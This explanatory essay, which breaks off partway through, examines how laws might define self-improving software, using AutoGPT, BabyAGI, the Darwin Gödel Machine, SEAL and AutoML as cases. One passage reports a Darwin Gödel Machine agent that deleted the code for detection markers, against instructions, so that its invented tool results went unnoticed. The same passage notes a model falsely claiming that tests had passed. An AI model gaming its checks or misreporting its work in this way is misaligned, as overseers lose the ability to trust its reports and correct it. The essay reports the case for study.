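# Defining Self-Improving and Self-Modifying Software in Statute

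## What self-modifying and self-improving software are

Self-modifying software changes its own code, settings or, if it is an AI model, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Self-improving software does the same and gets measurably better at something as a result. Both are old and mostly unremarkable. For example, programs rewrite parts of themselves to run faster or to install a security fix.

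Legislators have taken up the subject because of one kind of self-improving software, AI systems that help build better AI systems. A rule for such systems needs a definition that developers can understand and courts can apply, and ordinary language is a poor guide to writing one. For example, the phrase "software that changes itself" describes a browser's automatic updater fairly well but is a poor description of a laboratory in which one AI model trains the next.

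### Model weights and agent code

A modern AI system is built around a model, a very large set of numbers, called model weights, that a training process has adjusted until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on developers of the largest AI models, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how a model's inputs become outputs. Programmers do not write weights by hand, and a person cannot read a change in them the way they would read a changed line of code.

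Agent code is the ordinary software around the model. Engineers also call it scaffolding or a harness. It assembles the instructions the model receives (the prompt), gives the model tools such as a web browser, stores notes for later, and runs the model repeatedly until a task is finished. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) use the word "agent" only for a model inside such a loop, not for a model called once for a single answer.

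*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is everything around them (prompts, memory, tools and control logic). An update can replace either one alone. Producing new weights takes a lot of time and computing, and it changes the model's behavior broadly. Changes to Σ are quick to make and easy to undo, but they can still greatly affect what the agent does. A statute that mentions only "code" probably covers part of Σ and none of θ. Prompts and stored notes, which belong to Σ, are plain text, and a defendant would surely argue that text is not code.

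Ren and colleagues count only durable changes as self-improvement, so they leave the temporary state of a task in progress, such as the conversation so far, out of the pair. An agent that fails at something and then tries another approach has changed its behavior, but the lesson usually disappears when the task ends. A drafter needs a similar limit, because otherwise every chatbot would count as modifying itself with every message.

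### Modification, improvement and recursion

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, sorted self-changing programs by what the change achieves. Self-modification alone does not have to achieve anything useful. His example is a computer virus that rewrites its own appearance to evade a scanner but keeps the same underlying method. Self-improvement is self-modification that raises the program's measured ability, as when a genetic algorithm generates many variants of its parameters and keeps those that score best. In recursive self-improvement, each improved system carries out the next round of improvement.

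Improvement is harder to prove than modification. An inspector can see in a file that code has changed, but showing that it improved requires choosing a test and running it on both versions. Chen and colleagues define self-improvement as producing a better version of a system or its outputs, as judged by an evaluator such as a test suite, a scoring model or a human. Without an evaluator, there is no fact about whether the new version is better. Yampolskiy adds that a general-purpose system can get better in one area and worse in another, which makes it hard to claim that the new version is an improvement.

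The recursive idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to explain how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes this condition in full.

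Good's machine designs other machines and never has to edit itself, which matters for anyone drafting a law. A new AI system built wholly or partly by an earlier one is a successor system. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains, recursive improvement can therefore run through a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automated tests and data centers, with no single program rewriting its own code.

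An intelligence explosion also requires more than a self-improvement loop. Yampolskiy reports a version of the explosion argument by the philosopher David Chalmers, in which a system AI₀ builds a slightly more capable AI₁, which builds AI₂, and so on up to superintelligence. The induction works only if a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next system. Chalmers assumes this, but the assumption can fail. Each round may bring a smaller gain than the one before, in which case the loop runs but produces very little improvement.

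Writers also disagree about whether recursive self-improvement exists yet, mostly because they define it differently. Yampolskiy reserves the term for systems that get better at improving themselves, and in 2015 he knew of none. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses his scale and also finds no deployed system that qualifies. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, require only that a system modify itself, retain the changes, and use the updated version both for its tasks and for making further modifications. Many published methods meet this test, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own program. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) requires that a retained change affect how the next improvement is produced. A bill that banned "recursive self-improvement" without defining it would cover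 no deployed system under the strictest definition and much of current agent research under the loosest.

### Self-change in ordinary software

A code formatter, for example, tidies the layout of whatever source files its user names. If the user names the folder that holds the formatter's own source code, it edits that code in the same way. The user decides which files it edits and whether to keep the changes.

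A compiler translates source code that people can read into instructions that a processor can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so each version can build the next. People write the source code for each version and decide when to build it. Yampolskiy uses a related kind of program, one that optimizes code for speed, to show how repeated self-improvement can stop producing gains. Applied to its own source code, the program might gain 20 percent in efficiency on the first pass, 3 percent on the second, and nothing after a few more. With these illustrative figures, the program improves itself repeatedly and is about 24 percent more efficient after two passes.

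Just-in-time compilers, such as those in the engines that run JavaScript in web browsers, translate a program's code as it runs. They generate new machine instructions in memory and then run them. Each change follows rules that engineers wrote in advance, and no person reviews it.

Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds its Chrome browser, publishes the design of an automatic updater that keeps other applications and itself up to date. A scheduler starts the updater every hour. If at least five hours have passed since its last check, it can contact a remote server, and it installs what the server's reply specifies. The updater installs a new version of itself in a separate folder, where the new version tests itself. If the new version passes, it takes over and the old version uninstalls itself. The user need not approve anything at the time, and the human decision comes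 earlier, when Google releases the version. Google also ships a control copy of the previous version alongside the new one to compare how the two perform in the field.

A very common piece of software replaces its entire code unattended, after running a test on itself. Engineers, not the software, devised the improvement and wrote the new version that the updater fetched.

### What a statutory definition does

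A statutory definition determines whom and what the law's duties and penalties apply to, while other clauses impose those duties and penalties. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, divides a law's scope into four parts: what it regulates, whom, where and when. California's act uses linked definitions to set the first two. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained, or begun to train, such a model. Every frontier developer must publish certain facts before or when it releases a new model. If its annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding year, it must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. Changing one number in the definitions would change who owes these duties but not what the duties require.

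Each condition in a definition is an element that whoever enforces the law has to prove. This favors elements that can be proved from records, such as a count of operations or a revenue figure, over terms that experts are likely to dispute, such as "autonomously" or "recursive". California's act reflects this preference by requiring the Department of Technology, when it recommends changes to the definitions, to weigh how early a developer can tell that the law will apply, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) similarly calls for a definition that officials and courts can apply consistently without deep technical expertise. US courts can also strike down a prohibition as unconstitutional if it is too vague for ordinary people to understand.

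A definition can also be provable and still cover the wrong things. Schuett calls a definition over-inclusive if it takes in cases that the law's purpose gives no reason to regulate, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that the purpose does cover. Common definitions of AI have both faults. One that covers any system able to achieve goals in the world takes in game-playing programs, but leaves out a self-driving car that fails to achieve its goal because it cannot reliably recognize pedestrians. Such a car is presumably the kind a regulator most wants to cover. A statute that says "improves itself" would be under-inclusive in the same way, because it would leave out an agent that rewrites its own safety checks and becomes worse at its job.

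A naive definition, "software that modifies its own code", clearly covers Chromium's updater, and a prosecutor could prove the case from the project's public documentation. It probably also covers the just-in-time compiler, and the tidying tool when somebody runs it on its own source. The definition is appealing because it is short, easy to understand, and seems to describe what people worry about.

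The definition doesn't cover an AI model that writes a training plan, generates the training data and runs the training of a separate, more capable model, because the first model's own code and weights don't change. This case is the closest to Good's argument. Chen and colleagues, following an essay by the AI company Anthropic, place agents that design and train their successors at the far end of their scale of AI autonomy. A model that retrains its own weights may also fall outside the definition if weights don't count as "code".

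Changing "software" to "AI software" would exclude the updater but still not cover the successor. Most of the trouble comes from the words "its own". Yampolskiy noticed this difficulty from an engineering perspective. After enough rounds of recursive improvement, different code may have replaced most of the original, and it is unclear what "self" still refers to. He suggested thinking of a system that tries to create a different system, better at achieving the same goals. That is a more useful starting point for a statute than a program editing itself.

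### The five questions

Five questions pull apart the cases that the naive definition runs together.

1. **What changes?** The answer may be weights, agent code, settings, or a separate system altogether. The updater changes its own program files. The model that trains a successor changes nothing of its own and produces a new set of weights.

2. **Whose ability rises?** Yampolskiy borrows the term "non-recursive optimization" from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for a process in which one component does the optimizing and another gets optimized. Software that searches for good training settings, part of the field known as AutoML, usually works like this: the model it tunes gets better and the search program stays as it was.

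3. **Who approves each change?** Chen and colleagues distinguish a person who reviews every change, a person who audits the outcomes of an automatic process and controls release, and no human review at all. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed fall in the middle group. Human review, in the strict sense, means that a person examines a change before it takes effect, and merely starting the program does not count. A law that requires "human approval" without saying which it means leaves most current research in doubt.

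4. **Does the improved system run the next round?** For the updater the answer is, awkwardly, yes, since each new version installs the one after it. The same goes for a compiler that builds its successor. The question therefore has to be about the work of finding the improvement, which in both these cases people do. A model that trains a better model, which then designs and trains a third, passes on this stricter reading.

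5. **At what scale?** A student can run a self-editing agent on a laptop, and a large developer can run the same loop across a data center. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, is the usual yardstick, and California's 10^26 is one place to put the mark. Scale should not stand in for the fourth question, however. Yampolskiy points out that a system which merely acquires more memory or faster processors performs better without becoming any better at improving itself.

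## AutoGPT, BabyAGI and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Yohei Nakajima, an investor, posted the forerunner of BabyAGI on March 28, 2023. Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the software company Significant Gravitas, released AutoGPT on March 30, according to IBM's *What is AutoGPT?* Both are early agent programs that call OpenAI's GPT models from a loop of ordinary code, and neither rewrites itself in normal use. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, does rewrite itself, and its designers measured how much this helped.

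### AutoGPT

A user gives AutoGPT a goal in plain English. The agent code puts the goal and the available commands into a prompt, and a language model replies with the command to run next. The agent code runs that command, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. AutoGPT's documentation describes the design as letting a language model "decide what to do over and over" while the results go back into the prompt. An agent asked to sort a messy spreadsheet might write a short Python script, run it, read the error message and write a better script.

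The commands matter more to a drafter than the loop. The documentation covers the version now called AutoGPT Classic, in which the model can read and write files and run Python code. By default, the agent can reach only the files in its workspace folder. Changing one setting lifts that limit, though AutoGPT's user guide advises against doing so outside an isolated environment. Users can also switch off individual commands, including the two that run Python.

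By default, AutoGPT changes documents and scripts in a folder, plus a saved state that lets the user stop an agent and resume it later. If the limit is lifted and AutoGPT can write to its own source files, a single command from the model could overwrite them. This is much like the formatter that tidies its own source, except that a model picks the file. The loop would not test whether the new code was better. A definition that covered any system "capable of" modifying its own code would probably include AutoGPT for this reason, along with every other program that has permission to write to its own folder.

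AutoGPT does not become more capable from one round to the next, because the same model and agent code run every time. It is also small in scale, since it does no training and can run on one ordinary computer that sends its prompts to a model elsewhere.

Human approval is harder to classify because the user can turn it off. By default, the user has to authorize every action before it happens, which is human review in the strict sense. Starting the program with the option `--continuous` removes that step. The user guide calls continuous mode potentially dangerous and warns that the agent may run forever or take actions its user would not normally authorize. A separate option caps the number of rounds. Because the same copy of the program can run with or without review, a rule that sorts products into reviewed and unreviewed does not fit it well. The rule would have to consider how somebody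 runs the program and decide whether the developer or the user is responsible for that choice.

AutoGPT's developers no longer update the outside software that Classic relies on or fix security problems in it. AutoGPT is now a commercial platform that offers "a team of AI experts" for research, sales and similar office work. Customers can use it as a managed service or host it themselves.

### BabyAGI

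Fortune (2023) reported that Nakajima had noticed people using ChatGPT as a startup "co-founder" that produced business ideas and marketing copy, and thought GPT-4 might be able to run a whole company. He did not set out to build a self-improving program. A friend who saw his post about the prototype called it "babyAGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can, but Nakajima wrote that he did not mean to imply the program was one.

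The published script is 140 lines long, of which 105 are code. BabyAGI's README file describes an endless loop:

1. The script takes the first task from a list and sends it to the model, with the overall objective and the results of earlier tasks as context.
2. It stores the answer in a vector database, which retrieves text by similarity of meaning.
3. It asks the model for new tasks in light of the answer.
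4. It asks the model to put the whole list in order of priority, and starts again.

If the objective is to plan a conference and the first task is to list possible cities, the answer might lead to new tasks for pricing venues in each city. The README calls the functions that execute, create and order tasks "agents", but each just sends a different prompt to a model.

The script's code stays the same from one round to the next, and only its to-do list and store of results change. Both belong to Σ, which Ren and colleagues define as everything in an agent around the weights, and the stored results outlast the tasks that produced them. A definition broad enough to include an agent's memory would therefore cover this 105-line script because it keeps a record of finished work. Earlier results may well improve later answers, but the README reports no test of that. The loop has no approval step,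 and its scale depends on how much the user spends on calls to the model.

The project archived this program in September 2024, and its replacement does write code for itself. BabyAGI's package page describes the new version as an experiment based on the idea that the best way to build a general agent is to build "the simplest thing that can build itself".

The new BabyAGI stores its functions (small named pieces of code) in a database and loads them from there to run them. When a user makes a request, such as emailing today's sports score to an address, a function called process_user_input checks whether an existing function will do. If none will, it breaks the job into small reusable parts, generates a function for each and combines them into a final one. The database keeps all of these functions for later use. Another function, self_build, takes a description of a kind of user, such as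 a salesperson at a software company, and generates a set number of tasks that such a person might want done. It then runs each task through process_user_input without a user having requested it.

This version changes its own agent code on any sensible reading, although a defendant could argue that adding a function does not "modify" anything. New functions can be built from old ones, so the program's earlier output feeds into its later output. But neither of the two published examples rewrites the functions that write code, so the answer to the fourth question is at most a partial yes. It is unknown whether the program improves. The package page describes no test or human approval required before the program saves a new function, and it warns that the generated code is minimal and may need work.

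Nakajima says on the same page that he has never held a job as a developer and that nobody should use the software in production. The released files total less than 200 kilobytes, and he maintains them alone on nights and weekends. A law on unsupervised self-modification with no threshold for scale or ability would still cover this version, but probably not the original script or AutoGPT's default mode.

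### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine is partly named after an older and much stricter design, the Gödel machine. In *Goedel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described this design as a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has found a mathematical proof that the rewrite will help. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a formal system can make statements about itself.

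Schmidhuber briefly described the parts of the Gödel machine in *2006* (2007), an overview of AI's past and likely future. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own software and whatever its designers know about the environment. It also has a utility function, a formula supplied by the user that scores outcomes. A proof searcher tests pairs of candidate proofs and programs. When it finds a valid proof that using the program to rewrite the software would increase utility, the machine carries out the rewrite. The proof searcher is part of the software, so a rewrite can replace or even destroy it.

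Schmidhuber shows that any rewrite a Gödel machine makes is globally optimal with respect to its utility function, subject to Gödel's limits on what can be proved. The machine makes no change that it cannot first prove useful, which in practice rules out nearly all useful changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that receives an extra tool for running tests. The tool's effect depends on the model's training and on the task, even though it looks like an obvious gain. A tool that helps in one setup may confuse the agent in another, and no set of axioms is likely to settle in advance which will happen.

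The design is still useful to a drafter as an extreme case. It is fully recursive, since the part that finds improvements can itself be improved, and it has the strictest approval test anyone has proposed, but no person has to approve a change. A statute that required developers to "verify" each change before it took effect, without requiring a human to do it, would permit a Gödel machine to run without human oversight. The proof also covers only what the user wrote into the utility function, so a change could be provably beneficial and still cause harm that the function omits.

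### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes to its own code instead of requiring proof that they are improvements. A coding agent edits its own program, and the system measures the result on programming tasks. It saves every working version so that any of them can be the starting point for another attempt.

The search begins with one deliberately simple Python agent. It has a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files, which can view or replace only whole files. The model inside the agent is frozen, meaning its weights never change. Zhang and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, for all the self-editing work.

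Each round starts with the choice of a parent from the archive of working agents. The search program gives agent *i* a weight

w_i = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α_i − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n_i)

where α_i is the share of test tasks the agent has solved and n_i is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor favors high scorers, and the second favors agents that the search has neglected. For example, an agent that solves half its tasks but already has nine working children gets a weight of 0.05, about the same as a childless agent that solves only a fifth of its tasks (0.047). Any agent short of a perfect score keeps some chance of selection.

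Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads logs of the parent's failed attempts at a task and proposes one general improvement, written like a user's feature request. The parent then edits its own code to carry out the request, producing a child. The system tests the child on 10 tasks to check that it can still edit code, and on 50 more if it passes. On the SWE-bench benchmark, the most promising children are tested on another 140. The system discards children that no longer work and adds the rest to the archive, whether or not they outperform their parents.

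In the SWE-bench experiment, only 51.3 percent of new agents could still edit code. The archive exists partly because so many new agents fail, and partly because a change that lowers the score can turn out to be useful later. The best agent's ancestors included two, from rounds 4 and 56, that scored lower than their own parents.

### What the self-editing achieved

SWE-bench gives an agent a reported problem in a real software project and runs hidden tests on the agent's fix. Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a subset that human reviewers had screened. After 80 rounds, with one new agent per round, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of the tasks, compared with 20.0 percent for the starting agent. The run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, a second run raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

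The edits behind these gains are the kind a competent engineer would make. One let the editing tool view selected lines and replace a specific piece of text, so the agent no longer had to rewrite whole files. Others had the agent try a problem several times, taking earlier attempts into account, and use a model to pick the best solution. On SWE-bench, the resulting agent roughly matched the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced, but it was behind the best closed commercial agents.

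The best agent scored 38.0 percent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but 30.7 percent when Zhang and colleagues ran it on the full benchmark. Such a drop is normal when a search picks its winner on a small sample, because the selection partly rewards luck. The 50.0 percent score on SWE-bench may be somewhat high for the same reason, since it comes from a subset of at most 200 tasks that also guided the search.

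SWE-bench Verified has also lost much of its standing since then. Zhang and colleagues chose it because all its tasks were supposed to be solvable. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had published the subset, said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). Its audit of 138 problems that models often failed found that at least 59.4 percent had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Leading models had also seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

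These faults weaken the 50.0 percent score as a measure of skill more than they weaken the 30-point rise, because the first and last agents used the same frozen model on the same benchmark. Other tests also suggest that at least some of the gain was real. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, which was not used in its evolution, while the starting agent scored 14.2 percent. When Zhang and colleagues swapped in a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5 percent of SWE-bench tasks and the starting agent solved 19.0 percent. But the gain did not always carry over to other models. The agent that evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini scored only about one point higher on that benchmark than the starting agent when run with either Claude model.

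The most informative results for a legislator come from the runs in which Zhang and colleagues removed or changed one part of the system. The Polyglot column gives scores on the smaller set of tasks that guided the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any edits | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
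| Starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive; only the latest working agent survives | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the fourth version, the original agent writes every change instead of the improved agents, so the loop is not recursive. The SWE-bench score still nearly doubles, to 39 percent, and with recursion it reaches 50 percent. A law that applied only when "the improved system carries out the next improvement" would cover the recursive run, which cost $22,000, but exempt the non-recursive one, which cost about $10,000.

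Without the archive, the self-editing agent gains 3 points on one benchmark and nothing on the other. People wrote the archive and the rule for choosing parents, and the agents cannot modify either. The part of the system best described as "recursive" therefore achieves very little without this fixed search procedure. These comparisons are limited because Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The gap between 23 and 50 percent is probably too large to be chance, but the gap between 39.0 and 39.7 percent is too small to be meaningful.

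### The five answers for the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine changes the agent's code but not the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues foresee agents that rewrite their own training scripts and train new models, but left this to future work because of the expense. The system is a much clearer case of self-improvement than the newer BabyAGI because the agent's own ability improves and a benchmark measures the improvement.

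The evolved agent writes the next change to its own code, but o1 works out what the change should be, following instructions that people wrote. Whether the improved system runs the next round therefore depends on what counts as running it. If running it means finding the improvement, a separate, unchanging model does much of the work. Zhang and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to having the agent diagnose itself, and chose o1 because it reasoned better than the alternatives at the time. A developer who wanted to stay outside a recursion clause could deliberately keep the diagnosis separate, and would probably lose very little.

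The system's scale is modest and hard to express in training compute, which is zero because the system trains no model. All its spending goes on calls to models that other companies trained. A threshold of 10^26 training operations might apply to one of those companies but would never apply to the person running the search.

The paper's abstract lists "human oversight" among the precautions, while an appendix says the system evaluates proposed changes "without any human intervention". Both statements are accurate. Zhang and colleagues monitored the scores and code changes, and the archive preserves the system's full lineage for later inspection, but nobody examined a change before it took effect. This arrangement would probably satisfy a statute that required human oversight, but it would not satisfy one that required human review of each change.

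For safety, the team also ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach, with limited network access and a strict time limit on each run. The agents could edit only their own Python code, and the only goal was to improve their scores on programming tasks. The team did not use the evolved agents on real software. It reports no evidence of harmful behavior by the agents in these runs.

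In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues set the system to fix a fault in the agent's model. The model sometimes reported output from tools it had never used, such as claiming that all the tests had passed when none had run. The agent code inserted text markers whenever a real tool ran, and the scoring program checked for those markers in the model's own prose, where they meant that it had invented a result. The best possible score was 2.0. One agent reached 1.67 through legitimate changes, including a filter that removed invented tool results. Another reached 2.0 after only two modifications by deleting the code that inserted the markers, against explicit instructions. The false reports continued, but the scoring program could no longer detect them.

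Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking, and it matters for how a statute should define improvement. If the law counts any change that raises a measured score, the second agent is the most improved program in the experiment, but if the law requires a real gain in ability, it excludes the agent even though the agent disabled a check on its own behavior. A definition based on self-modification would cover the agent whether or not its ability improved. Human review could also help, because the edit was a short, readable change to one file and a reviewer would have had a good chance of noticing it.

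### Successors

Later systems mostly refine the search or open more of the program to editing. Wenyi Wang, Schmidhuber and others published the Huxley-Gödel Machine in 2025, with a subtitle that, as Zhou and colleagues cite it, includes the phrase "human-level coding agent development". Ren and colleagues describe its main idea as measuring the productivity of a whole clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. A mediocre agent whose descendants do well can then count for more than a strong agent whose line has stalled. Zhang and colleagues had assumed that an agent that is better at coding is also better at modifying itself. Looking at descendants is a more direct way to measure an agent's ability to produce better successors, which is what matters for recursion. A regulator could likewise judge a system by what its successors can do, as well as by its own score.

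*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), by Changzhi Liu and colleagues, uses the phrase "recursive self-improving coding agents" in its subtitle. If a statute left "self-improving" undefined, a prosecutor could quote such a title as evidence that the statute covered the software.

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed method to search for changes. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, make the modification procedure editable, which brings them closer to Schmidhuber's original idea, though without the proofs. Gödel Agent uses monkey patching, which means replacing parts of a program in memory while it runs. This need not change any file on disk, so the program's source files might be identical before and after a run. A definition that refers to "source code" could therefore miss a program that had rewritten most of itself.

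Live-SWE-Agent, which Ren and colleagues also cover, alters its own agent code while it is trying to fix a software problem, mainly by making itself new tools. If it keeps the tools for the next job, it modifies itself in the same sense as the newer BabyAGI. If it discards them, a definition limited to lasting changes excludes it, even though its agent code may have changed considerably during the job.

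### SEAL, a model that updates its own weights

All of these systems work on agent code. SEAL, which *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduced, changes the weights. Suppose a model has to absorb the contents of a document. It first writes a self-edit, which may consist of training examples based on the document along with settings for the training run. An ordinary training procedure then adjusts the model on that material:

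θ′ ← SFT(θ, SE)

Here θ is the old weights, SE is the self-edit, θ′ is the new weights, and SFT is supervised fine-tuning, or further training on worked examples. The updated model is then tested on the task.

A second loop trains the model to write better self-edits by rewarding those that lead to high test scores. The model should therefore get better at writing self-edits as well as at the task. This comes close to recursion in Yampolskiy's strict sense, which requires a system to get better at improving itself.

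People still decide much of how SEAL changes itself. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that gathers new data or rewrites the agent code. In SEAL it can contain only training data and hyperparameters, which a fixed procedure turns into new weights. The paper describes the loop for Qwen3-8B, a small model with about eight billion weights. Training a model of that size on a billion tokens (short pieces of text) takes about 5 × 10^19 operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. This is roughly one two-millionth of California's threshold.

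The loop has no step at which a person approves a self-edit. Adding one would be easy because a self-edit is mostly readable text, but it would achieve less than reviewing the Darwin Gödel Machine's edits. A reviewer can tell roughly what a program will do from a changed line of code, but can learn how training examples affect a model's behavior only by testing it after the update. For weights, a requirement of human review before a change takes effect would therefore have to mean that somebody tests the new version before it replaces the old one.

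A statute can cover both SEAL and the Darwin Gödel Machine by naming weights as well as code. It is harder to cover a variation that *Self-Adapting Language Models* suggests in passing, in which one model writes the self-edits and a different model learns from them. The training loop would be almost the same, but a definition limited to systems that modify "its own" code or weights would exclude it, just as it would exclude a model that trains its successor.

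## AutoML and AlphaEvolve: programs that improve other models

Engineers have long used software to improve AI models other than itself, mostly under the name AutoML. The term covers programs that search automatically for good models, settings or training procedures. If a drafter deletes the words "its own" from a definition to cover a model that trains its successor, the definition will also cover AutoML, much of which is routine work that a student can do on one graphics processor (GPU).

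### Hyperparameter search

A hyperparameter is a setting that somebody chooses before training begins. One example is the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. Engineers usually cannot calculate the best value in advance, so they try several.

Suppose an engineer wants to compare four learning rates, four batch sizes (the number of examples the model sees between adjustments) and four depths (the number of layers). A short script trains a model with each of the 64 combinations, tests them all on data held back from training, and keeps the best. This process, called a grid search, runs overnight without anyone looking at the individual trials. It probably produces a better model than the engineer's first guess would have, but it doesn't change the script's own code.

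A grid becomes too large to search when there are many settings to tune. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) extracted 14 hyperparameters from a real training script. Testing every combination of four values for each would take about 268 million runs, or about 2,550 years at five minutes a run. Practical tools therefore try only a sample of combinations. Random search ignores earlier results when choosing them, while TPE (Tree-structured Parzen Estimator) uses those results to estimate which settings do well and draws the next trial from among them.

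TPE's code stays fixed during a search, but its record of past trials grows and its choices tend to improve. A definition that treated stored results as part of the program would cover TPE for the same reason it would cover the original BabyAGI script.

### Neural architecture search

The architecture of a neural network is the number of layers it has, what each layer does and how they connect. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used a small network, the controller, to design larger ones. In their image experiment, the controller chose the filter height and width for each layer, each from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64, which gives 64 options per layer. Even the smallest networks in the search had six layers, which allows about 69 billion designs before counting the different ways to connect the layers.

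The search repeated four steps:

1. The controller wrote out a design as a string of choices.
2. The program built that network and trained it on 45,000 small photographs from a standard collection, CIFAR-10.
3. It tested the network on another 5,000 photographs and turned the accuracy into a reward.
4. A reinforcement learning rule adjusted the controller's weights.

The rule estimates the direction in which to move those weights, θ_c, from a batch of m designs:

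∇J(θ_c) ≈ (1/m) Σ_k Σ_t ∇ log P(a_t | a_1, …, a_(t−1); θ_c) × (R_k − b)

J is the controller's expected reward, a_t is the choice it made at step t of a design, R_k is the reward for design k, and b is a running average of earlier results. The update makes each choice in a design more likely next time if the design beats that average, and less likely if it falls short.

Zoph and Le trained 800 networks at a time on 800 GPUs. The search took two weeks, according to *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field. After trying 12,800 designs, they ran a small grid search over the training settings of the best one. The final network had an error rate of 3.65 percent on the test images, 0.09 percentage points lower than the best earlier model with a similar design. One existing model in their comparison did better, at 3.46 percent.

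Nobody reviewed the 12,800 trials individually. The search also fits the phrase "software that modifies its own weights to improve its performance" uncomfortably well, because the controller's weights changed throughout and its network designs improved. But the networks it designed only classified photographs, and none became the controller.

The search was very large for its time, but it falls far below California's threshold of 10^26 operations. If each GPU ran at 10^13 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of the best GPUs of 2016, 800 GPUs would perform about 10^22 operations in two weeks. That is a ten-thousandth of the threshold, and it was spread over thousands of separate networks.

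### AutoML-Zero

Zoph and Le's controller could only combine parts that people had already designed. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) removed most of those parts and searched for whole learning algorithms, starting from empty programs. Each candidate program has three functions: Setup prepares its memory, Predict gives an answer, and Learn adjusts the memory after seeing the correct answer. The search could fill these functions with any of 65 operations. Real and colleagues chose these operations because people typically learn them by the end of high school, and deliberately left out anything specific to machine learning.

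The search works by evolution. Each process keeps a population of 100 to 1,000 programs, usually picks 10 at random and copies the best of them. It then usually changes the copy by adding or removing an instruction, randomizing a whole function, or altering one detail of an instruction. The copy replaces the oldest program in the population. Good programs are rare, as few as one in 10^12 even for a trivial task, so the search has to be fast. It typically used 100 to 1,000 processes for five days, and each processor core could test 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second. At those speeds, 1,000 processes test roughly one to four trillion programs in five days.

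The evolutionary search rediscovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights. On simple image tasks, it then found programs that outperformed such a network. These programs used techniques researchers already knew, such as averaging the weights over the course of training.

A law that required human review of every trial would in effect ban this experiment, since nobody can read a trillion programs. Reviewing only the winning program would take very little work, because it is short enough for an expert to read.

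Every candidate with a working Learn function also improves itself in a trivial sense, because it adjusts its own stored numbers and so makes better predictions. Every other model in training does the same. A statute that covered any program that improves by changing its own weights would therefore cover all of machine learning.

Real and colleagues compare their work with 1980s research on programs that improve themselves, and write that they "have dropped the self-reflexivity requirement". The evolved programs learn to classify images. The code that runs the evolution never adopts any of them, and its rules for copying and changing programs stay the same throughout the run.

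### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, also evolves programs, but a language model proposes the changes. It resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine in keeping an archive of earlier versions, but it works on whatever code its user supplies. According to Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, the user provides a complete starting program, which can be very crude, and marks the blocks that the system may change. The user also writes an evaluator, a function that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. Then the loop begins:

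1. AlphaEvolve takes a parent program and several others from its database and puts them in a prompt, with their scores.
2. A Gemini model, from Google's own family of language models, proposes an edit to the parent.
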